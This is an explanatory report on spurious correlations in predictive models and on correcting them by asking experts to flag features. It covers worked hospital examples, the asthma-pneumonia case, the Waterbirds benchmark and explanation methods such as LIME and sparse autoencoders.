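# Correcting spurious correlations by asking people which features a model should use

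## What a spurious correlation is and what a person's flag adds

A predictive model is a program that learns from past cases, called training data, to predict the outcome of new ones, such as whether a patient will die in hospital or whether an email is junk. A feature is anything the prediction can depend on, such as a word in a note, a column in a table or a region of an image. Some features are correlated with the outcome only because of how the past cases came about. For example, if a hospital uses a particular note template on the ward that takes its sickest patients, the template's wording will be correlated with death, though it has nothing to do with anyone's illness. Researchers call this a spurious correlation. People disagree about how broadly to use the word "spurious", but in this report a spurious feature is one whose link with the outcome in the training data is not expected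 to hold where the model will be used.

A model trained only for accuracy will use a spuriously correlated feature whenever it helps on the training cases. One remedy is to ask people who know the subject to look at what the model relies on and flag what it should not use. A developer then changes the model accordingly. A flag is a person's statement that the model should, or should not, use a given feature.

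### One template line, two hospitals

In an invented example, Hospital A trains a model to predict death from patients' notes. Half of the training notes come from patients who died. A line of template text, T, appears in 90% of those notes and 10% of the others. A clinical sign, S, appears in 80% of the notes from patients who died and 20% of the others. Among patients with the same outcome, T and S are independent.

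These figures are enough to work out the best possible model by hand. Before anyone reads the note, the odds of death are even. Finding T multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and not finding it divides them by 9. For S the factor is 0.8/0.2 = 4. In log odds the contributions add, so T contributes ln 9 ≈ 2.20 in either direction and S contributes ln 4 ≈ 1.39. A note with T but without S comes to 2.20 − 1.39 = 0.81, which is a 69% chance of death, so the model predicts death. A note with S but without T comes to −0.81, so the model predicts survival. S therefore changes the model's confidence but never its prediction.

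Now hospital B adopts the model. Half of its patients die too, but its staff put T in half of all notes, whether or not the patient dies.

| Patients | Notes per 1,000 at A | Notes per 1,000 at B | Model with T and S: correct | Model with S only: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Died, T in the note | 450 | 250 | 100% | 80% |
| Died, no T | 50 | 250 | 0% | 80% |
| Survived, T in the note | 50 | 250 | 0% | 80% |
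| Survived, no T | 450 | 250 | 100% | 80% |
| All patients at A | 1,000 | | 90% | 80% |
| All patients at B | | 1,000 | 50% | 80% |

With T, the model scores 90% at home and 50% at B, which is no better than a coin flip. Without T, it scores 80% at both. A difference like this between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on is called a distribution shift. The usual measure of the damage is worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst. Across the four groups in the table, worst-group accuracy is 0% with T and 80% without it.

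Removing T lowers accuracy at A by ten points. If A will only use the model on its own notes, written with the same template, then T is not spurious for that purpose and flagging it does harm. The model with T is right exactly as often as T matches the outcome, so T is worth keeping wherever it matches more than 80% of the time.

### Waterbirds

The best-known benchmark for this problem uses pictures of birds. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of landbirds have land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The test set spreads both kinds of bird evenly over both backgrounds. A standard image network classified every training picture correctly and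 averaged 97.3% accuracy on new pictures, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

Sagawa and colleagues then trained networks to reduce the error of whichever group was doing worst, a method called group distributionally robust optimisation. With early stopping, it brought worst-group accuracy to 86.0% and average accuracy to 93.2%. But the method needs a group label on every training image. In a real dataset, someone would first have to decide that the background is the problem and then label it in thousands of images. Waterbirds is also easier to work with than real datasets because backgrounds are balanced in its validation set, which developers use to choose training settings. Sagawa and colleagues warn that a skewed validation set would make those choices harder and noisier.

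*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) still uses Waterbirds, including a version with corrected labels and another in which the minority group has a different mix of species. The PDE method had slightly higher worst-group accuracy than the paper's own method on the original data, but lost about 34.7% after a change in the minority group. A good worst-group score is evidence that a method handles the shift described by the chosen groups, but not much evidence that it handles other shifts.

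### Why more notes from hospital A do not help

Developers normally test a model on held-out data, cases they set aside before training. Held-out notes from A contain T in the same proportions as the training notes. On these notes, the model with T scores 90% and the model without it scores 80%, so a developer who relies on this test picks the wrong model for B. More notes from A would only make the developer more confident in that choice. Sometimes the held-out scores do not differ. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) shows that one training procedure can produce many models with equally strong held-out scores that behave very differently in deployment. Its examples include clinical risk prediction from electronic health records.

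Worst-group accuracy on A's notes alone exposes the fault only if the developer already suspects T and groups the notes by it. If the developer groups them by S instead, the model without T scores 0% in its worst group, because it is wrong whenever S is wrong, while the model with T scores 90%.

A more sophisticated statistic can't settle it either. Suppose T were a laboratory result that bears on death everywhere, and S an abbreviation that only A's doctors use. A's notes could contain exactly the same counts, but the right correction would be the opposite one. In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) give an example with two yes/no features, one matching the label 75% of the time and the other 85%, in data pooled from two sources. The pooled data are identical whether the first feature is stable and the second varies from source to source, or the reverse. They also prove that the same ambiguity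 arises generally when nobody records which source each case came from.

Another test used pictures of handwritten digits in two colours. The stable feature was the digit's shape in one dataset and its colour in the other. A method called EIIL, which infers the sources, scored 67.2% on test data when shape was stable and 17.8% when colour was. A method that was given the true sources scored 66.4% and 84.7%. Methods that infer the sources can work well, but they rely on an assumption about what spurious features look like, which can be wrong.

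So data from a second hospital would help if the link between T and death differs there. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* that, for a simple linear model, no amount of data identifies the stable features if the spurious link is the same in every source. A sister hospital with the same template on the same kind of ward would add nothing. Their analysis also predicts that a few different sources can be more useful than many similar ones.

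### What a flag adds

A clinician who reads T knows at once that it is boilerplate. This is a fact about how the notes came to be written, and the counts don't contain it. Flagging T is also quick, because a single flag covers every note that contains it, whereas collecting notes from a second hospital is slow and marking groups means going through the cases one at a time. *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances* (Raghavan, Madani and Jones, 2006) reports that people took 2.8 seconds on average to judge a word or phrase and 14.3 seconds to label a document.

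In theory, a person's flag can save a learner from an unlimited number of mistakes. In *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025) construct a problem in which each case is an endless string of yes/no features and the label equals one of them. An adversary who chooses the cases can make a learner that sees only labels go wrong every time. If a teacher answers the learner's first mistake by naming the feature that matters, the learner makes no more mistakes. The paper also shows that wrong feedback can do more damage than wrong labels alone. If a perfect teacher would limit the learner to d mistakes, feedback that is wrong in k rounds can raise the worst case to roughly (k + 1)d, and for some problems no algorithm does much better.

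An inexact statement can still be useful. Sagawa and colleagues ran a second experiment on photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the spurious feature was gender. In place of gender, they used "wearing lipstick" and four unrelated attributes in training. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using gender and 37.8% with ordinary training. The experiment used labels on every image rather than flags, but it suggests that naming something close to the spurious feature gives much of the benefit.

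### Showing, asking, changing and checking

Using flags takes four steps, which the hospital example can illustrate.

1. The developer shows people what the model relies on. Such a display is called an explanation, and it may cover one case or the whole model. Here it could be a short list: T, 2.20; S, 1.39.
2. The developer asks which features the model should not use. A clinician flags T.
3. The developer changes the model. With two features it is enough to delete T and fit the model again; a large neural network has no single entry to delete and needs other methods.
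4. The developer checks the result, and here A's overall accuracy misleads, because it falls from 90% to 80% precisely when the correction has worked. The check needs notes from B, or those notes from A in which T and the outcome disagree.

The steps repeat because one round may not be enough. If the template has a second line that always appears with T, a model without T can use that line instead, and someone has to notice. In *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) survey systems that follow this pattern and describe two benefits, which are that explanations help people understand the model and that responding to them gives people control over it. They also observe that standard evaluation does not easily catch a model that relies on a confound, such as a watermark that happens to appear with one label, unless someone looks at explanations.

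### Where the method came from

Researchers were asking people about features long before they used the answers to remove spurious ones. Bar Oz and colleagues trace the idea to Croft and Das's 1990 work on document retrieval. In the 2000s it spread through text classification, mainly as a way to save labelling. In each round of Raghavan and colleagues' system, a person gives one document's category, then chooses from ten words or phrases those that would help tell the categories apart. The program multiplies the counts of the chosen ones by ten. In a test on news stories about Hurricane Mitch, with seven labelled documents and answers that people had given beforehand, this raised the F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms) from 0.04 to 0.60. In *Closing the Loop*, Settles (2011) made the exchange fast enough for live use. None of this work was meant to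 solve the two-hospital problem. Raghavan and colleagues counted a word as a right answer if it was among the most informative in the labelled data, and by that standard T is a better answer than S.

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2010) added explanations to the exchange in *Explanatory Debugging*, and Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) tested the idea fully in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*. The later paper argued that a system should explain its predictions accurately and completely without overwhelming the user, and that the user should be able to correct the explanation directly and undo the correction. Its prototype, EluciDebug, looked like an email program and sorted messages about hockey from messages about baseball, starting from ten labelled examples. Forty participants could see the words the classifier used and add, remove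 or reweight them, while 37 others could only label messages. After half an hour, the first group's classifiers had an average F1 of 0.85 from 47 labelled messages each, compared with 0.77 from 182 for the label-only group. The first group also scored 52% higher on a test of how the system worked. But when the researchers rebuilt the classifiers with every word in the labelled messages as a feature, the label-only group's classifiers did better, 0.94 to 0.87. This limits the case for flags as a way to save effort, but it matters less for spurious features, since more labels from hospital A would not have fixed the problem.

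Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, turned the exchange into a general training method, explanatory interactive learning, in which people correct a model's explanations as well as its answers. Their program, CAIPI, picks a case, predicts its label and displays the parts of the case that drove the prediction. The method adds a way to correct predictions that are right for the wrong reasons. The person marks the parts that should not have counted, and CAIPI adds copies of the case to the training data with those parts altered and the label unchanged. Teso and Kersting tested such corrections on pictures of clothing with a small patch in one corner, whose shade depended on the label in training and was random in the test. An uncorrected network scored 48%, and adding one altered copy of each training picture raised that to 82%. This test is close to the two-hospital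 problem, but no person supplied the corrections. A program given the patches' locations randomised the patches in every picture. The 17 students in the user study judged whether a classifier had learned the right rule, but did not correct it.

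## Deciding what makes a predictor legitimate

Flagging the template line T was easy, because its link with death disappears at hospital B. Most features are harder to judge. A legitimate predictor is a feature that the model ought to be allowed to use for a stated purpose, but "should the model use this?" can mean at least five different things:

1. Does the feature cause the outcome, or reflect something that does? On a common definition, X causes Y if changing X would change Y. A raised white blood cell count doesn't kill anyone, but it can reflect an infection that does.
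2. Will the feature's link with the outcome hold at the places and times where people will use the model?
3. Will anyone know the feature's value when the model has to make its prediction? If not, the training data contain what researchers call data leakage.
4. Is it lawful and fair to use the feature for this decision?
5. Does the link make sense to someone who knows the subject?

A feature can pass some of these tests and fail others, so two experts who agree on all the facts can still give it opposite flags if they apply different tests.

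### What researchers mean by "spurious"

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, for instance because it arose by chance or because a third factor drives both variables. Few machine-learning researchers use the word that way. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) classifies 287 papers by the reasons given for calling a correlation spurious, with some papers in more than one category.

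| What is wrong with the correlation | Papers | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| It does not hold on new data | 126 (44%) | Which new data? |
| It is irrelevant to the task | 104 (36%) | What exactly is the task? |
| Using it does harm | 80 (28%) | What counts as harm? |
| A person would not use it | 53 (18%) | Which people? |
| It is not causal | 12 (4%) | How can anyone tell from past records? |

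One of Bell and Wang's examples is a program that looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals. It relied partly on a metal token that technicians place on the patient, which shows up in the corner of the image. The token's position helped predict pneumonia because both the position and the rate of the disease varied by hospital. But the token is irrelevant to the disease and useless at a new hospital, relying on it could harm patients, and no doctor would diagnose from it. Any of these is a reason to remove the token, so researchers can all agree to do so without noticing that they mean different things by "spurious".

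People disagree about less obvious cases. Bell and Wang point out that no correlation holds in every conceivable dataset, so a researcher who demands that correlations hold "in general" would have to reject all of them. Requiring a model to use only what a person would use is also hard to reconcile with the aim of building systems that diagnose better than people do.

### Causes and stable links

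Tide height and the brightness of the night both depend on the moon's phase. Neither affects the other, so a statistician would call their correlation spurious. But it is stable, and Bell and Wang note that a model could predict tides from moonlight reasonably well.

In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested whether causal features are more dependable than others in new settings, as many researchers expect. For each of 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education, they compared models trained on all the features with models trained only on those that plausibly influence the outcome. The models with all the features were more accurate in every task, in both the original setting and new ones. Using only causal features also did not reduce the loss of accuracy when models moved to a new setting.

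*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) disputes what this means. Some non-causal features in those tasks were stable, so they could be expected to help, while the links between several causal features and the outcome changed from place to place. Nastl and Hardt did not check for stability when they chose the features, so the reply argues that their results count against the assumptions behind causal methods in these datasets more than against the theory. Either way, an expert's remark that a feature "isn't a cause" is a weak reason to remove it from a model that only has to forecast. The remark matters more when people will act on the forecast, as the next case shows.

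### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which patients with pneumonia would die. The plan was for hospitals to admit the patients at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. As Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, tell the story, neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up one weight per feature. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived.)

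The project also tried a less accurate program that produced readable rules. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the project's doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but after some thought they said the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that these patients died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

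The model estimates P(death | asthma, usual care), and for these patients usual care mostly means intensive care. But to decide whom to send home, a doctor needs P(death | asthma, sent home). Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of asthmatic patients die in intensive care and 25% die at home, and that 95% of them go to intensive care. Their recorded death rate is then 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 25% = 6%. If 11% of other patients die, asthma looks protective. A hospital that sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 8% would send home all the asthmatic patients, and deaths among them would rise from 60 to 250 per 1,000.

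As with the template line, testing on held-out patients or on records from a second hospital with the same practices would not expose this. The link between asthma and lower mortality breaks only when a hospital starts to act on the prediction. Asking about causes doesn't help much either, since asthma does lower the recorded death rate through the care it prompts.

The researchers chose logistic regression over the neural networks for use on patients. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem in a network, but they were worried that they couldn't inspect the networks to find other patterns of the same kind. For example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, if pregnant women also got more aggressive treatment.

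Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the datasets, which covers 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died. They used a model that adds up one curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features, so an expert can inspect and redraw each curve. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care, but they had no account from doctors to support this, as they did for asthma. They recommend investigating before anyone edits the model.

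The doctors wanted the model to use asthma in the opposite direction, as a sign of higher risk, so flagging it as a feature not to use would be a mistake. If a developer deletes the feature, the model gives asthmatic patients roughly the same risk as similar patients without asthma. In the invented example, that is about 11%, when their risk at home is 25%. Caruana and colleagues mention the option of reversing the feature's effect, but the records contain little evidence on how large the new weight should be, because so few asthmatic patients went without the extra care. Withholding care to find out would be unethical, so someone has to choose the weight by judgement.

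Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, describes the unedited model as correct for actuarial use and good for health insurers, but in need of repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under usual care, and the model was trained to predict that.

### A blood test at four in the morning

Medical records contain many patterns that come from what clinicians do. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) measured how well these patterns predict three-year survival. They used records of 272 types of laboratory test from 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals.

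For white blood cell counts, the hour of the test mattered more than whether the result was normal. Of the patients with a normal count at 4 am, 85.4% were alive three years later. At 4 pm, the figure was 93.0% for patients with an abnormally low count and 91.4% for those with an abnormally high one. Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, so a test at that hour is a bad sign whatever its result. A short gap between tests was also a bad sign. Survival was only 78.9% among patients with a normal count less than a day after their previous one.

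After adjusting for age, sex and race, Agniel and colleagues found that merely having a test on record was associated with survival for 233 of the 272 types of test. Most of these were associated with lower survival, but 22 were associated with higher survival, including cholesterol tests that doctors order at routine check-ups. For 174 types, the test's result or timing improved on a prediction from age, sex and race alone, and for 118 of those the timing predicted survival better than the result did. Each of these models used one type of test, so the study does not show that timing would add as much to a model that already had the patient's diagnoses and drugs.

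The hour of a test is clearly not a cause of death. As Agniel and colleagues remark, no clinician would delay a test to improve a patient's chances. But it does reflect something real, which is that a doctor who saw the patient was worried. Whether a model should use it depends on what the model is for:

- Agniel and colleagues suggest that insurers could use such signals to forecast costs or life expectancy, and that researchers could use them as a rough measure of how ill patients are. In these uses, the doctor's worry is useful information.
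- A tool that warns doctors about patients in danger is a more doubtful case. A score that depends on the doctor's worry partly tells doctors what they already think. It could also be falsely reassuring about a patient whose illness nobody has noticed, who is the patient such a tool most needs to find.
- A model for use at other hospitals is doubtful for another reason. Agniel and colleagues warn that a model built on their data might work only at the two hospitals it came from, and that such models need updating as practices change. If a hospital moved its routine blood tests to 4 am, the hour would soon mean much less.

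Signals like this are easy to miss because ordinary medical features can contain them. In the pneumonia data, a zero for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, meant that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal. Caruana and colleagues' model predicted a lower risk for patients with a zero, presumably because doctors had not ordered the test for people who looked well. An expert who sees only the feature's name would probably approve it as a sound clinical measurement.

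The same data show why it matters when a value becomes known. One of the 46 features is whether the patient was "admitted through ER". That is a reasonable predictor of death for someone already in hospital, but its value isn't known yet if the model is meant to help decide whether to admit the patient. Someone who knows when staff enter each item is best placed to notice this problem, which has nothing to do with medicine or causation.

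### A film title and the word "not"

In text, a feature can be misleading on its own and still be necessary. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) compares two kinds of word that researchers have called spurious. The title "Titanic" may go with positive reviews because famous films tend to get good ones, but replacing it with another title leaves the reviewer's opinion unchanged. "Not" may go with negative reviews, and a model that calls every review containing it negative will make mistakes. But the model still needs the word to tell whether a phrase like "it's not good" is praise.

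Joshi and colleagues describe the difference with two probabilities. Let x be a feature, such as a word, and y a label, such as "negative". Write Y(X = x) for the label a text would have if someone put x into it, and Y(X ≠ x) for the label it would have if someone replaced x with something else that fits. Then:

- The probability of necessity is P(Y(X ≠ x) ≠ y | X = x, Y = y). Among texts that have both the feature and the label, it is the chance that replacing the feature would change the label.
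- The probability of sufficiency is P(Y(X = x) = y | X ≠ x, Y ≠ y). Among texts that have neither, it is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label.

The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency are both averages over the rest of the text. "Titanic" is low on both, so it is irrelevant. "Not" is high on necessity but low on sufficiency. A sentence such as "the movie is brilliant" is high on sufficiency, because adding it to a neutral review will probably make the review positive. Joshi and colleagues define spuriousness as one minus the probability of sufficiency. They admit that this definition is strict, since context can change the effect of almost any word. Estimating the probabilities also takes human work, because someone has to label each altered text.

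Correlations in the training data are a poor guide to either probability. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) shows this with imaginary restaurant reviews. Suppose that 80% of the pizza reviews are positive and 80% of the sushi reviews are negative. "Pizza" then predicts a positive review, though replacing it with "sushi" would not change any review's sentiment. Now suppose that four sentences are equally common: "the food was great", "the food wasn't great", "the food was disappointing" and "the food wasn't disappointing". "Wasn't" appears in one positive and one negative sentence, and so does "great". Neither word is correlated with the label, yet changing either one reverses the label. Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness cannot be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the subject.

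The distinction affects what a developer should do with a flag. Joshi and colleagues used sentence pairs in which the model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Their irrelevant feature was two exclamation marks, which they had added mostly to one kind of sentence pair. Their necessary feature was word overlap, the share of words in the second sentence that also appear in the first. High overlap often goes with implication, but "the actor paid the doctor" does not imply that the doctor paid the actor.

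In one experiment, they balanced the training data so that the feature no longer predicted the answer, then trained the model on pairs with the feature and tested it on pairs without it. When the feature was exclamation marks, the model was about as accurate on pairs without them as on pairs with them. When the feature was word overlap, the model did badly on low-overlap pairs, even with balanced training data. In another experiment, they erased the feature step by step from the network's internal representation. Erasing exclamation marks did little harm, but erasing word overlap greatly reduced accuracy on the pairs they tested, such as those with high overlap and no implication.

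A person who looks at "not" and a person who looks at "Titanic" may both object to how the model uses the word, but the developer needs a different instruction from each. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (He, 2022) states that a model should be insensitive to irrelevant features and sensitive to necessary ones. The useful flag for "not" is "don't rely on this word alone", which people can't record on a form that offers only "use" and "don't use".

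### Using a sensitive attribute or erasing it

Some correlations are stable but still objectionable. Bell and Wang give the example of a filter for abusive posts. Much online abuse targets minorities, so words for minority groups predict abuse and probably will continue to. But a filter that relies on them also blocks harmless posts by people who call themselves gay or lesbian.

The usual remedy is to remove all information about the sensitive attribute, such as gender or race. *InterFair* (Majumder, He and McAuley, 2023) argues that a model should sometimes use this information instead, as long as it does so fairly and explains how. The task is to predict a person's occupation from a short biography without being influenced by gender. In a biography of the fashion model Angela Lindvall, the word "model" hints at her gender but also states her job, so removing every hint of gender would also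 remove the word that states her occupation.

InterFair shows a user how much each word contributes to the predicted occupation and how much it reveals about gender. The user can reply in ordinary language, for instance by saying that a certain name is a woman's name. A language model turns the reply into higher or lower gender scores for particular words, and the system then adjusts how much it relies on those words. In a pilot, five people with no background in machine learning found it confusing to change the scores directly and preferred to write sentences. Five others who had taken a machine learning course had no trouble with the scores.

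Ten people then used the system on 500 biographies. In the table below, the gender score is the F1 of a separate program that guesses gender from the words the model relied on, so lower is better. The last two rows use the more successful of two ways of applying the feedback.

| System | Occupation correct | Gender score |
|---|---|---|
| Model that reads the whole biography | 81.1% | 0.98 |
| Model trained to erase gender | 36.7% | 0.35 |
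| InterFair before any feedback | 80.1% | 0.38 |
| InterFair, users keep the predicted occupation | 80.1% | 0.30 |
| InterFair, users may change it | 85.2% | 0.33 |

The third row, which involves no user feedback, is the best evidence for using gender information sparingly. InterFair's starting model came close to the full model's accuracy with a far lower gender score, while the attempt at complete erasure ruined the predictions. User feedback added less, and the rise to 85.2% is hard to interpret because users had read the same biographies that Majumder and colleagues used to measure accuracy, and could steer the system away from answers that looked wrong. The system did not store their feedback, so it would repeat the same mistakes on the next biography.

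There is still a serious case for erasing the attribute, because a flat ban is easier to state and enforce. Bell and Wang recall Amazon's experimental recruiting tool, which marked down women's CVs because it had learned mostly from men's. If an employer allows a hiring model to use gender "fairly", someone has to decide what is fair, and Majumder and colleagues concede that this is subjective. They also warn that a user could push the system towards more biased predictions, and they discarded such feedback from their results.

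An accurate correlation is not necessarily a legitimate predictor. Most nurses are women, for example, and a system that relies on this fact may help to keep it true. Fair use makes the most sense when the same words convey both the sensitive information and the answer, as in the biographies. It is harder to defend when the model's output decides who gets a job. A subject expert can't settle either case alone, because legitimacy also depends on the law and on the people the decision affects.

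### Wording the question for an expert

Suppose a developer shows a doctor the pneumonia model and asks, "Is asthma relevant to whether a patient dies of pneumonia?" The doctor will say yes, the developer will leave the model as it is, and hospitals will send asthmatic patients home. Asking whether the model's link between asthma and death makes sense would at least prompt the doctor to object, but the same question would also lead the doctor to reject the hour of a blood test, which is useful for some purposes. People can also be wrong about which words are predictive.

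A better question names the decision, the time of the prediction and the place of use. The following wording is a suggestion based on the cases above, and would need testing on real experts:

> Emergency doctors at hospital B will use this model to decide whether an adult with pneumonia should stay in hospital or go home. It makes its prediction after the first examination, before anyone has decided where to treat the patient. It learned from the records of past patients at hospital A. It predicts a lower risk of death for patients with a history of asthma than for similar patients without asthma.
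>
> 1. Will the doctor at B know about the asthma when the model makes its prediction?
> 2. Why might patients with asthma have died less often at A?
> 3. Would you expect the same at B among patients whom the doctor sends home?
> 4. Should the model use asthma as it does now, use it in the opposite direction, use it only in combination with something else, or ignore it? You can also answer that you don't know.

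The second question lets the doctor mention intensive care, and the third is about what would happen without it. The fourth has enough answer options to cover both asthma and the word "not". The questions don't cover whether using the feature is lawful or fair, which the hospital should ask other people as well.

If we changed the first sentence so that an insurer will use the model to forecast deaths under present care, the third question would have to be about patients who get that care. A doctor could then reasonably answer the fourth question with "as it does now".

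## Showing people what the model relies on

Researchers found the asthma problem only because one program produced readable rules. Most models don't, so a developer has to compute a display of what the predictions depend on. The choice of display limits what people can flag, and people can still approve a model even when the display shows them a fault.

### Six kinds of display

| Display | What the person sees | What they can flag | What stays hidden |
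|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a linear model | A list of features, each with a number | A word or column, for all cases at once | What a column really records, such as a zero that means "not measured" |
| Highlighted words or image regions | One case, with the parts that moved the prediction | That word or region | Anything absent from that case; properties with no location, such as blur |
| Risk curves | Predicted risk across the range of one variable | A jump, a dip or a wrong direction | Why the curve has that shape; combinations of variables that nobody has plotted |
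| Named concepts | A score for how much a prediction depends on, say, "hospital tag" | A whole concept | Any concept that nobody thought to name |
| Example patches | The images that most activate one internal unit, with the relevant region marked | A visual pattern that recurs across images | Units not on display; signals with no visible form |
| Sparse autoencoder latents | The texts that most activate one latent, often with a short description | An idea, whatever words express it | Ideas spread over several latents; weaker activations unlike the top texts |

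Unlike weights and curves, which describe the whole model, a highlight describes one case, so a person has to look at many to tell whether the model regularly relies on a feature. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) reduces this work by combining highlights over named parts of images across a dataset. For models that recognised people's actions, the combined results showed that those trained on less biased photographs generally relied less on rock, water and sea, and more on the person.

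A large network has too many weights to read, but a developer can simplify its last step. A typical image network ends with a linear formula that turns about 2,000 internal features into a score for each class. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) refitted that formula with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. This left 20 to 30 features per class and lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. They showed people pictures of five features with their weights, without naming the class, and asked which of three images the model would score highest. People were right 63% of the time with the short formula and 36% with the full one, compared with 33% for random guessing.

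The short formula also exposed a fault that was hard to see in the full one. Developers had retrained a detector of toxic comments because an earlier version treated words for religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity. Wong and colleagues found that the retrained model now used such words as strong evidence that a comment was harmless. When they added "christianity" to toxic comments that the simplified model had caught, it let 74.4% of them through, and the retrained model with its full formula let 62.2% through.

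### How a program highlights words

LIME, a widely used method, identifies which words matter in a single text by deleting some of them and measuring how the prediction changes. For a note from hospital A that contains both the template line T and the clinical sign S, the model with both features gives odds of death of 9 × 4 = 36 to 1, or a probability of 97.3%.

1. The program makes copies of the note with some words missing. If T and S are the only things it can delete, there are four versions, including the original.
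2. It runs the model on each version. The predicted risk is 97.3% with both, 69.2% with T only, 30.8% with S only and 2.7% with neither.
3. It gives each version c a weight π(c), which is larger for versions closer to the original.
4. It fits a small linear model to these predictions. If f(c) is the large model's output, and T(c) and S(c) are 1 when version c contains that feature and 0 otherwise, the program chooses the w's that minimise the sum of π(c) × [f(c) − w₀ − w_T T(c) − w_S S(c)]².
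5. It colours each word by its weight.

Here the answer is w₀ = 0.027, w_T = 0.665 and w_S = 0.281, which reproduces all four predictions exactly. A clinician would see T in a much darker colour than S.

When a note has hundreds of words, the program can try only a sample of the possible deletions, and it usually limits how many words get a weight. The small model is an approximation that holds only for texts close to this note. It also adds up a separate effect for each word, so it describes words like "not" poorly, because their effect depends on the words around them. For pictures, the program blanks out patches instead of deleting words.

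Other methods use gradients. A gradient map shows how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. SmoothGrad averages these maps over copies of the image with random noise added. Integrated gradients adds up the maps along a path from a baseline image, such as a black one, to the real image. Grad-CAM makes a coarser map from one of the network's late layers.

### How a sparse autoencoder produces latents

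A network can also rely on features that aren't expressed by any single word, such as a worried tone. One way to look for these features is to represent the network's internal activity as a long list of units, most of which are zero at any moment.

1. A developer runs many texts through the network and records the activity at one layer. Each word, or piece of a word, gives a list x of perhaps a few thousand numbers.
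2. An encoder turns x into a much longer list, z = max(0, Wx + b). Each entry of z is a latent.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild the original activity from the latents, as x̂ = Dz + c.
4. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to make the error ‖x − x̂‖² small while keeping most latents at zero. It does this either by adding a penalty λΣzᵢ or by keeping only the largest few entries.
5. For each latent, the developer collects the texts that activate it most, and a person or a language model describes what they have in common.

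Since only a few latents can be active at once, training favours latents that each represent a recurring pattern. If the texts that most strongly activate one latent all came from hospital A's template, in several wordings, a clinician could flag those wordings together and a developer could switch the latent off.

A description can be wrong, so researchers test whether it predicts which other texts will activate the latent. In *C²R* (2026), three people repeated this test on 30 latents from a small language model, making 450 predictions each. Their predictions matched a language model's 97.3% of the time, which supports using a language model for this test. The paper is mainly about two faults that matter for flags. In feature splitting, one idea is split across several latents, so a flag on one of them misses the rest. In absorption, a narrow latent activates instead of a broader one in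 some cases that the broader one should cover.

None of this tests whether a person who browses latents would notice a spurious one. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for example, a program picked which latents to remove from a profession classifier, using a probe trained to detect the spurious signal. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) used latents to look for spurious features in datasets, but had a language model rank the latents by how spurious they seemed. It concluded that spurious correlations were not the main reason classifiers built on latents failed on new kinds of data.

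### Whether highlights land on the fault

Researchers usually test a display by deliberately introducing a fault and checking whether the display shows it. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) trained a network on images of birds pasted onto sky and dogs pasted onto bamboo forest. Given only the backgrounds, the network still classified sky as "bird" and bamboo as "dog" 97% of the time.

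They then compared maps from 15 highlighting methods with two ideal maps, on a scale where 1 means identical. The first ideal map gives all the weight to the background, in the pattern the method itself produces when there is no animal, and all 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against it. The second marks the whole background evenly and the animal not at all, and 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against it, while two scored below 0.1. So most of the maps did mark the background, though less cleanly than the higher scores suggest.

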